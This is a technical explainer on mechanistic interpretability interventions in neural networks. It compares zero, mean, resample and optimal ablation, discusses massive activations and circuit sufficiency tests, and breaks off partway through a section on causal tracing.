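# Ablation, Causal Tracing, Activation Patching and Extreme-Value Edits: Locating What the Parts of a Neural Network Do

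## Finding what a part of a neural network does by changing it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. Much of its evidence comes from interventions. A researcher overwrites an internal value while the network runs, lets the rest of the computation continue, and compares the output with that of an unmodified run. If the network completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" before the change but not after it, the changed part influenced the answer.

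It is harder to determine how the part contributed to the answer. The part may hold the fact, pass it along from elsewhere, or keep later parts in the conditions they need to work. The result also depends on what the researcher replaced the original value with. Some researchers delete the part's contribution. Others restore its original value in a run they have corrupted with noise, copy in a value from a run on another prompt, or force the part to a value it would never reach on its own. Researchers can use these edits to answer different questions, even when the code differs by only a single line.

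### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers, the embedding, for each one. The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

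$$x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x^{l} + h^{l}_{\mathrm{attn}}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + h^{l}_{\mathrm{ffn}}(x^{l,\mathrm{mid}})$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, $h_{\mathrm{attn}}$ is the output of the layer's attention block, and $h_{\mathrm{ffn}}$ is the output of its feed-forward block, which most authors call the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block.

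Each block contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions. A head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the current position. The head's query and key weight matrices determine which positions it draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them.

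The MLP works on one position at a time, and its units are neurons. Neuron $j$ has an input vector $k_j$ and an output vector $v_j$. For input $x$, it computes its activation $s_j = \sigma(x \cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and adds $s_j v_j$ to the residual stream. Many newer models multiply in a second "gate" term when they compute the activation, but each neuron still adds its activation times one fixed vector (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The input therefore changes only the size and sign of what the neuron adds.

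After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an output matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum of contributions from every head and neuron, apart from the final normalisation. This makes it reasonable to speak of a part's contribution.

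A component is any part that a researcher picks out for study: a layer, a head, a neuron, a direction in the space of activations, or a single weight. Its activation is the value it takes on a particular input, while weights are the fixed numbers that training produced. An edit can target either. An activation edit lasts for one run and can be limited to one token position. A weight edit changes the network on every input until someone reverses it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablated single weights and looked for the texts on which the network's predictions changed. In transformers with mostly zero weights, a short description written by a language model correctly identified those texts for 12 to 31% of the weights. Setting a neuron's activation to zero on every input, however, has the same effect as deleting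 its output vector from the weights.

### The logit difference

Researchers usually measure the effect of an edit with the logit difference, which is the network's score for one answer minus its score for a rival answer.

For example, a network given the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" might assign a logit of 14 to "Mary" and 11 to "John". The logit difference is 3, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 for "Mary". If an edit changes the logits to 12.5 and 12, the difference falls to 0.5 and the odds to about 1.6 to 1. The edit's effect is the change in the difference, −2.5. An edit that raised both logits by 2 would have an effect of zero. Researchers usually want such an edit to count as zero, because it changes how strongly the network predicts a name of any kind but not the odds between the two names.

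Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability because components add to logits, and the same addition can produce a large or small change in probability. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability of the answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can mislead in a run where the wrong name has a much higher logit than the right one. An edit that only damages the network can bring all the logits closer together, which looks like a partial recovery of the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits as well.

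### Four choices that define an edit

Each edit requires four choices: the component to change, the value that replaces its activation, the input the network runs on, and the output to measure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) edited a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They ran the network on a recording of rain, replaced the output of the first feed-forward module with the output that module had produced for a vacuum cleaner, and measured the logits of the two classes. The vacuum-cleaner logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the classification switched from rain to vacuum cleaner.

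Judea Pearl's do-operator, from the mathematics of causality, gives a notation for the overwriting: do(A = a′) means that A has the value a′ because someone set it there, whatever its usual causes would have produced. With M for the output measure and x for the input, the effect of an edit is

$$M(x;\ do(A = a')) - M(x)$$

Changing any one of the four choices changes what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the Colosseum prompt. Replacing a component's activation with its value from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark. Using the value from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead finds the parts that track the language of the text. Replacing the activation with zeros could remove information about the landmark, the language, or anything else the component was carrying.

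Names for these edits are a mess. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching. Cirillo and colleagues use "activation patching" broadly, for replacing an activation with zero, with an average or with a value from another input. A comparison of the methods needs narrower senses:

- Ablation replaces an activation with a value meant to carry no information about the current input, such as zero or an average.
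- Causal tracing is the procedure that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022: add noise to the input embeddings, then restore one internal state at a time.
- Activation patching replaces an activation with the one that the same component had on a real contrasting prompt.
- An extreme-value edit (a descriptive name, not a standard one) sets a component far outside its natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs.

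### Five things that "located here" can mean

Researchers who report that a function is located in some component may be making any of five claims. The examples are invented.

1. The information is present: a simple classifier can tell from the activations of layer 10 whether the subject of the sentence is plural.
2. The information is used: changing only that plural signal in layer 10 changes the network's next word from "are" to "is".
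3. The component is necessary: without head 7, the network no longer completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
4. The component is sufficient: copying one MLP output from a Colosseum run into a Louvre run changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome".
5. The knowledge is stored in the component's weights: the MLP weights of layer 6 are what turns a representation of the Colosseum into one of Rome.

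Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Researchers have documented the gap between presence and use the longest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of work between 2016 and 2019 in which researchers trained small classifiers, or probes, to extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. The probes often succeeded, which shows that the information is present in the layer, but later layers may never use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to the same gap in human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

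A component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, because of how components combine. To test whether a component is necessary, researchers break it during a clean run (a pass on the original input). To test whether it is sufficient, they restore it during a corrupted run (a pass on an altered input that changes the answer). Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, then both are necessary, because breaking either one destroys the answer, but neither is sufficient, because restoring one alone achieves nothing. If C can work with either one, restoring A or B is enough, but breaking only one has no effect. In the second case, a researcher who only removed one component at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

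Brains contain arrangements of this second sort. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on the motor cortex of mice, where both hemispheres carry activity that predicts the animal's next movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. So either hemisphere could maintain the plan and restore the other.

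Of the claims drawn from activation edits, the claim that a component stores a fact is the furthest from what the edits measure. An effect at an MLP block does not show that the block stores a fact, although researchers often describe these blocks as memories, in which the input vectors detect a pattern and the output vectors write the associated knowledge. A late component's output depends on what the earlier layers wrote, so restoring that output also restores the results of their work. In a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using a head that copies "Nobel" to the next position and a neuron, one layer later, that responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output in a corrupted run is enough to bring back "Prize", although the network needs the head to produce the answer on its own.

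A component may pass several of these tests and still be unexplained. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance (changing the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (the operation it performs). To identify the role, they recommend naming the operation in advance and predicting which downstream quantities an edit should change and which it should barely change.

### From lesions to mediation analysis

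The strategy is much older than language models. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), philosophers of science compare mechanistic interpretability with two practices in the life sciences: decomposition, which breaks a phenomenon into sub-functions, and localisation, which assigns each sub-function to a part of the organism. Neuroscientists have long localised functions through lesion studies, in which they damage or silence a region of an animal's brain and observe what the animal can no longer do.

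Neuroscientists also learned early how much the conclusion depends on the type of damage. Hu and colleagues recount that suddenly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, whereas permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. Their explanation is that sudden silencing disturbs the downstream circuits. An experimenter who had only silenced the region would have concluded that it was necessary for song.

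Researchers at DeepMind applied the lesion study to image classifiers in 2018. They deleted neurons one at a time and in groups, and measured the drop in accuracy. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reported that the neurons that responded to a recognisable class, such as cats, were not especially important. Accuracy changed little without them, so what a neuron responded to was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it.

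Today's edits descend more directly from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in language models. They changed a word such as "nurse" in a prompt to an explicitly gendered one such as "man" and measured how the network's preference between "he" and "she" changed. Then they kept the original prompt and gave a single neuron or attention head the value it would have had on the changed prompt. The resulting change in preference was the part of the effect that passed through that component. Unlike a lesion, which removes a part, this edit shows what happens when the part carries different information, which would be hard to test with brain surgery.

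### What counts as a part

All of these experiments require choosing which components to edit, and researchers disagree about which to choose. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons, which seem the obvious choice, are a poor one because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 fired for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread over many neurons. Much of the field moved to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn these directions from the activations.

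In 2026 opinion began to shift back towards treating neurons as meaningful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the classic evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed shape that both images share. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

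Critics questioned that last point. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, since the neuron may do something else in combination with others.

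Two further results from November 2026 depend less on judgements about meaning, because they involve edits. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through a large Qwen model, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range. So an experimenter who ablates a neuron on randomly chosen text will usually see no effect, whatever the neuron does when it fires strongly.

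In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons write into the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could have several jobs on different inputs and still do only one at a time. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at this neuron's inputs would count two unrelated jobs, but it has a single job if judged by its output.

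The neuron is still not the right unit for every question. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a model can still recall a fact after losing any one neuron that helps to recall it. Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test at neighbouring scales. After finding a selective neuron, researchers would check whether the wider population can perform the same function without it.

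## Ablation: removing a component and choosing what replaces it

Ablation removes a component to see what the network can no longer do. A transformer has no setting for "absent", so removing a component means replacing its output with another value, and later layers compute with that value even if it is zero. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) points out that nothing in the architecture favours one replacement over another, so the researcher has to choose.

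Training can provide a value to replace a removed component's activation. Under dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, a network learns that a zero means a component has stopped working. But Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* why this is little help for studying an existing network. Retraining produces a different network, and dropout encourages it to spread each function over many components, which makes functions harder to locate.

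### Four values to write

Let $A(x)$ be a component's activation on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the network's output when a researcher overwrites that activation with $a$. The inputs come from a set $D$ chosen for the task under study. The common methods then differ only in $a$:

- Zero ablation: $M_A(x, 0)$.
- Mean ablation: $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')])$, which writes the component's average over the set.
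- Resample ablation: $M_A(x, A(X'))$, which writes the component's value on another input $X'$ drawn at random from the set.
- Optimal ablation: $M_A(x, a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\ M(X)\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the edited network's predictions are from those of the unmodified network $M$.

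In all four cases, the replacement value does not depend on the current input. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Adding noise to an activation is only a partial ablation, because some of the original value remains.

To see what each method removes, it helps to split the activation in two, as Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, do:

$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the component's average and $\delta(x)$ is its deviation from that average on input $x$. Only the deviation can carry information about the input. Suppose an attention head writes 10.5 in some direction when the sentence's subject is plural and 9.5 when it is singular, and the two cases are equally common. Then $\mu$ is 10, and $\delta$ is +0.5 for plural subjects and −0.5 for singular ones.

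| Method | Value written on a plural sentence | Average $\mu$ | Deviation $\delta(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | deleted | deleted |
| Mean | 10 | kept | deleted |
| Resample | 10.5 or 9.5 | kept | swapped for another input's |
| Optimal | $a^*$ | moved to the least harmful constant | deleted |

If the damage equals the square of the change, mean ablation does average damage equal to the variance of $A$, which is 0.25. Resampling does twice that, 0.5, because the original and the replacement both vary. Zero ablation does damage equal to the variance plus $\mu^2$, which is 100.25. All three remove the same information about singular and plural, but zero ablation makes the component look about 400 times as important as mean ablation does, because almost all of its damage comes from removing the constant $\mu$.

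The mean is also the optimal constant in this example, but it may not be in a real network, whose loss is not a simple square. A component that is always either +5 or −5 has an average of 0, a value it never takes, and later layers may react strangely to it. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) found neurons in the language model RoBERTa whose activations have two peaks, neither at zero. The paper proposed peak ablation, which replaces a component's value with its most common one. When a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B were ablated, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. In a vision transformer the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. Small gaps are to be expected, since most of these neurons are centred on zero and the three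 methods write nearly the same number. Resampling was usually much worse (18 to 27% in Mistral), but the replacement values came from runs on random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which is harsher than drawing them from other inputs of the same kind.

### Optimal ablation: separating lost information from false information

To judge a component's importance, Li and Janson ask how well the network could have done on the task without it. They distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. It can remove information that later layers needed, which they call deletion, or introduce wrong information, which they call spoofing.

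Their main test case is a task called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, is given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should predict "John". If a researcher overwrites a head's output with its value from a sentence about Anna and Tom, the later layers lose whatever information the head carried about John, which is deletion. They also receive evidence for Tom and may process the sentence as if it were about Tom. Because other heads still carry information about Mary and John, the later layers also receive a combination of names that no training text ever produced, and their response to it may be meaningless. The last two effects are both spoofing, and neither measures how much the network relied on the head.

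Every total ablation deletes the same thing, namely everything the component knew about the input. If two of them do different amounts of damage, the difference must therefore be spoofing. The proof that the optimal constant has the least of it takes two steps. Write $g(a)$ for the expected loss when the researcher writes the constant $a$ on every input. Any total ablation draws its replacement from some distribution that does not depend on the input, so its expected loss is an average of $g(a)$ over that distribution. An average cannot be lower than the minimum, which is $g(a^*)$. Hence

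$$\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}} \le \Delta_{\mathrm{any\ total\ ablation}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in loss that the ablation causes. The excess of any other method over $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is spoofing. What remains in $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is mostly deletion but not purely so, since a component that always carries strong, exact information may have no neutral value to write.

There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start with the component's mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, the method used to train networks.

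In a comparison of six ablation methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation did not come from lost information.

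The inflation varies between components, so researchers can't ignore it when comparing them. Li and Janson also ranked the components by activation patching, using matched prompts with different names. Optimal ablation gave nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.907, where 1 would be identical). Mean ablation and resampling reached about 0.83, and zero ablation only 0.590. A researcher who relied on zeroing would have picked out a noticeably different set of important components. Agreement with activation patching is reassuring but doesn't prove a ranking correct, because patching is also an intervention.

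The same idea improves causal tracing, which usually adds noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Li and Janson instead replaced those embeddings with an optimal constant. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, the average probability of the right answer was 30.6% on the original prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant, so the noise had left some usable information about the subject.

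With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the final token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas with noise no window of five attention layers at that position recovered more than 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The constant thus gave a map with a few strong locations and little in between. Three single attention layers (30, 32 and 34) each recovered more than 8%, while Meng and colleagues had restored several adjacent layers at once because the effects of single layers were so small. Li and Janson leave open whether the sharper map helps with editing facts.

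The method's weak point is its optimisation. Gradient descent looks for the constant that best restores the network's answer, and that constant may send the computation along a route the network does not normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but argue that a network is unlikely to keep many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. The danger seems modest when researchers fit one constant for one component, but it grows when they fit a constant for every component outside a circuit.

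### Massive activations: a constant the network cannot lose

Zero and mean ablation differ most when $\mu$ is very large and $\delta$ is very small. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found such activations in the residual stream in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, a hidden state for a short sentence has about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. The largest is around 2,000, about 10,000 times the median magnitude of 0.2. The massive activations are always in the same two dimensions, and occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

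These values barely change with the text. Over 100 passages, the largest one averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0. In the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, the mean was −1,277.5 and the standard deviation was 14.6, about 1% of the mean's magnitude.

Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run. They measured perplexity, which expresses the uncertainty of a model's predictions as roughly a number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. Setting the activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity for LLaMA2-7B and from 4.88 to 5,729 for the 13B model. Setting them to their mean values left the perplexities at 5.47 and 4.88. The 7B model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests was 68.95% before the edit, 36.75% with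 zeros and 68.94% with means. Zeroing the same number of activations of ordinary size did not worsen the results.

A researcher who only zeroed these activations would rank them among the most important in the model, while one who only mean-ablated them would conclude that they do nothing. Both results make sense if later layers depend on a large constant that carries almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues traced part of that dependence to attention. In the layers after the massive activations appear, heads direct most of their attention to the few tokens that carry them, and what the heads retrieve from those tokens acts as a constant bias, whatever the input.

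Zeroing does not wreck every model, however. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a much wider range of models, this time with the special token that normally marks the beginning of a text. A selection of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unmodified | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
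| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing the massive activations with their mean did almost no harm in any of the models, so the claim that these activations are close to constant holds up well. The claim that the model cannot do without them holds only for some models. Even within the Gemma 3 family, zeroing them ruined the 4B model but barely affected the 12B one. Owen and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which models collapse and found only a weak pattern. Zeroing tends to do more damage when the massive activations rise steeply in the first few layers, stay flat through the middle and fall steeply at the end. There are exceptions, so for now the only way to find out whether a model tolerates zeroing is to try it.

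### When the choice matters in practice

Massive activations are an extreme case, and researchers more often ablate attention heads or groups of ordinary neurons. Before they start, they can quickly compare a component's average with its deviation from that average. Zero and mean ablation are nearly the same edit if the average is close to zero, but they can give very different results if the average is large compared with the deviation.

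In some recent work, zero ablation and mean ablation give similar results. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads behind particular skills. They switched off random subsets of heads, measured the accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, zeroing the top five heads for mathematics cut accuracy on school word problems by 40.6 percentage points, and mean ablation cut it by 36.3. On plain arithmetic the losses were 60.2 and 55.4 points. Both methods lowered the average score on general language tests by only 1 point. The differences between the methods are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the conclusion that these heads matter for mathematics doesn't depend on which replacement is used. Because mean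 ablation preserves a head's average output, most of these heads' effect must come from how their output varies with the input.

That check covered only the mathematics heads. Bair and colleagues also found a few "universal" heads in the first two layers, which they set aside because zeroing one damages many skills at once. Zeroing a single head in the second layer of the same model lowered its mathematics score by 81 points and its score on the general tests by 38, and the model began to repeat itself. Another of these heads attends almost entirely to the token that marks the start of the text, where massive activations tend to appear. Mean ablation would be most informative here, because it could separate heads that perform a general computation from heads that only supply a constant.

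Agreement between the methods can also be less meaningful than it looks. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they ablated the 1% of residual-stream units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then measured how much worse the model became at preferring the grammatical sentence. Across phenomena, the correlation between the drops under zero and mean ablation was 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

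The "mean" in this experiment was a single number, the average over all units in all layers, and the experimenters set every ablated unit to it. In the five models with high correlations, this number was between about 0.00001 and 0.0001, so mean ablation was nearly identical to zero ablation and the results were almost guaranteed to agree. This agreement does not show what would have happened if each unit had been set to its own average, as in the definition above. The results diverged when the number was further from zero, as it often was in GPT-2 XL.

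The choice of replacement also affected the control. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for randomly chosen units. Replacing them with the shared mean lowered it by 7.88% and 5.82%, respectively. The damage from the selected units hardly changed, but the margin over random units shrank from about 6 points to 2. That margin supports the claim that these particular units handle grammar, so a researcher who reported only the damage to the selected units would have called the result robust and missed that the evidence had weakened.

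Mean ablation may also fail to distinguish between groups of components. Park and colleagues compared a reasoning model with the model it was trained from, and looked for attention heads that became active only after the extra training. In a pilot on competition mathematics, they mean-ablated five of these new heads and, separately, five heads from the original model's circuits. Both edits reduced the score from about 60 to about 50. Park and colleagues attributed this to using a mean. A mean is a reasonable replacement when all the prompts share a template, because the head then does similar work at each position. Open-ended mathematics problems differ in length, content and how far the reasoning has progressed at any given token, so an average over them may not correspond to any normal state of the head.

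Park and colleagues therefore used zero ablation for their main results, and described it as a test of what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely. It separated the groups more clearly, but not necessarily more accurately. On the same competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 intact, 59.0 without the new reasoning heads, 53.0 without the original model's heads, and 0 without a group of heads from a circuit for trivia questions. One would not expect trivia heads to hold mathematical ability, and a score of 0 is what one would expect if zeroing them had removed a constant that the whole model relied on. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the corresponding heads lowered the score on these problems by only 2.4 points and raised the score on a harder competition from 40 to 50. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model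 needs the heads under complete removal.

### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

Researchers who believe they have found a circuit, a small group of components that together produce some behaviour, often also test it by leaving the circuit intact and ablating the rest of the network. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient for it.

The replacement value matters far more in this second test. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and divided it into 46,080 components, each a single neuron or one channel of an attention head. For a given prediction, Oskin identified the components that contribute most to the predicted token's score, then ran both tests with three replacement values.

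| Replacement | Circuit removed: prediction changes | Only circuit kept: prediction survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

Removing the circuit gives almost the same result whichever replacement values are used. The circuit's large contribution disappears in every case, and the tens of thousands of untouched components keep the inputs to later layers close to normal. They also make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. The keep-only test replaces everything outside the circuit, so nearly every value that the surviving components receive is a replacement, and the result depends heavily on which replacements the experimenter chose.

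Zero does best mainly because it removes the large positive and negative contributions from outside the circuit. Most of the contributions to a token's logit cancel. In Oskin's model, the negative contributions to the predicted token's logit typically total 20 times the net contribution in its favour. To use invented numbers, the components might add 210 to the logit and subtract 200, for a net score of 10. If a circuit supplies 9 of those 10, the background (everything outside the circuit) adds 201 and subtracts 200. Zeroing the background removes both totals and leaves the circuit's 9 with nothing subtracted from it. The token can even end up with a higher logit than in the intact model. With resampling, the background values come from other texts, so the two totals no longer have any reason to cancel for this token. A 5% mismatch between them shifts the logit by 10, which is more than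 the whole circuit contributes.

Survival under zero replacement is still only 33%, because the circuit's components recompute their activations from what is left, and many have lost the inputs that activated them. Oskin therefore wrote a search that restores the missing components that supplied those inputs until the prediction returns, then removes every component the prediction doesn't need. The resulting sets had a median size of eight. For 12% of predictions, the token's embedding alone gave the right answer even with every component at the position zeroed, so Oskin excluded them. On the remaining 115 predictions for which the search succeeded, eight randomly chosen components never reproduced the token.

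To test whether these small sets depend on the empty background, Oskin ran a simpler version of the search with a more natural background, a fixed linear estimate of what each layer normally adds to the residual stream. The median set had 18 components with this background and 16 with zeros. Small sufficient sets therefore exist with both backgrounds, but each search adapted its set to its own background, so the same set may not work with both.

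Li and Janson ran keep-only tests with optimal ablation, again on GPT-2 small. They defined a circuit by its edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, and replaced the signal along every edge outside the circuit. For indirect object identification, the best 1,000-edge circuits had a loss 88% lower under optimal ablation than under resampling, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 32% lower than with values from matched prompts. On this measure, small circuits account for much more of the model's behaviour than earlier tests had suggested.

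Li and Janson also re-examined circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. Under the older replacement methods, an automatic search found circuits with fewer edges and 84 to 85% less loss than the handmade ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the handmade one by only 29%. On a second task, in which the model completes a range of years such as "started in 1812 and ended in 18", the improvement was 42% under optimal ablation and 70 to 84% under the other methods. Li and Janson take the smaller gap as a sign that the older methods penalised good circuits for spoofing by the parts outside them. But the gap would also narrow if the fitted constants were making up for something the handmade circuits lack, and we can't tell from the loss figures alone which explanation is right.

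The reply about wasted capacity matters more here, and Oskin's searches give some reason to doubt it. When Oskin started the search from a random group of components instead of the circuit, it still found a sufficient set for 85% of predictions, with the same median size. On average, the two sets shared only about a third of their combined components, and in a fifth of cases they shared none. This means a network can have several small groups of components that can each produce the same word, though it isn't evidence of dormant mechanisms, since all of these components may be active on ordinary text. A keep-only test can identify one of these groups, but it can't show that this is the group the intact network depends on. The mathematics heads in Llama are the opposite case. Bair and colleagues found that the model needs these heads, but it performed poorly when most of the other heads were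 removed.

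## Causal tracing: corrupting the input with noise and restoring one state

In causal tracing, the researcher damages the input so that the network no longer gives the right answer, then looks for internal states that bring the answer back. Ablation instead tests what the network loses without a component. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a language model recalls facts, then used the results to choose which weights to change when editing a fact.

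### Three runs on one prompt

One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the network should complete with "Seattle". Tracing this fact takes three kinds of run:

1. Clean run: the network processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. Corrupted run: the researcher adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and leaves the other words alone. The standard deviation of the noise is three times that of the embeddings themselves. The network now usually gets the answer wrong.
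3. Restored run: the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites the residual stream with its saved clean value. The later layers then compute from one clean state and many corrupted ones.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of which states can bring "Seattle" back. With $P$ for the probability of the right answer, the map uses two quantities:

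$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

For example, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced a similar prompt about the Space Needle. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.4, that state's indirect effect would be 0.399.

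The noise has to be this strong for the method to work. When Meng and colleagues reduced its standard deviation to that of the embeddings, the corrupted run barely differed from the clean one, so there was almost nothing to restore.

### Two places where restoration works

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoration worked best at two places:

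| What they restored | Token | Layer | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | last of the subject | centred on 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | last of the subject | – | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | last of the prompt | centred on 32 | 8.0 |

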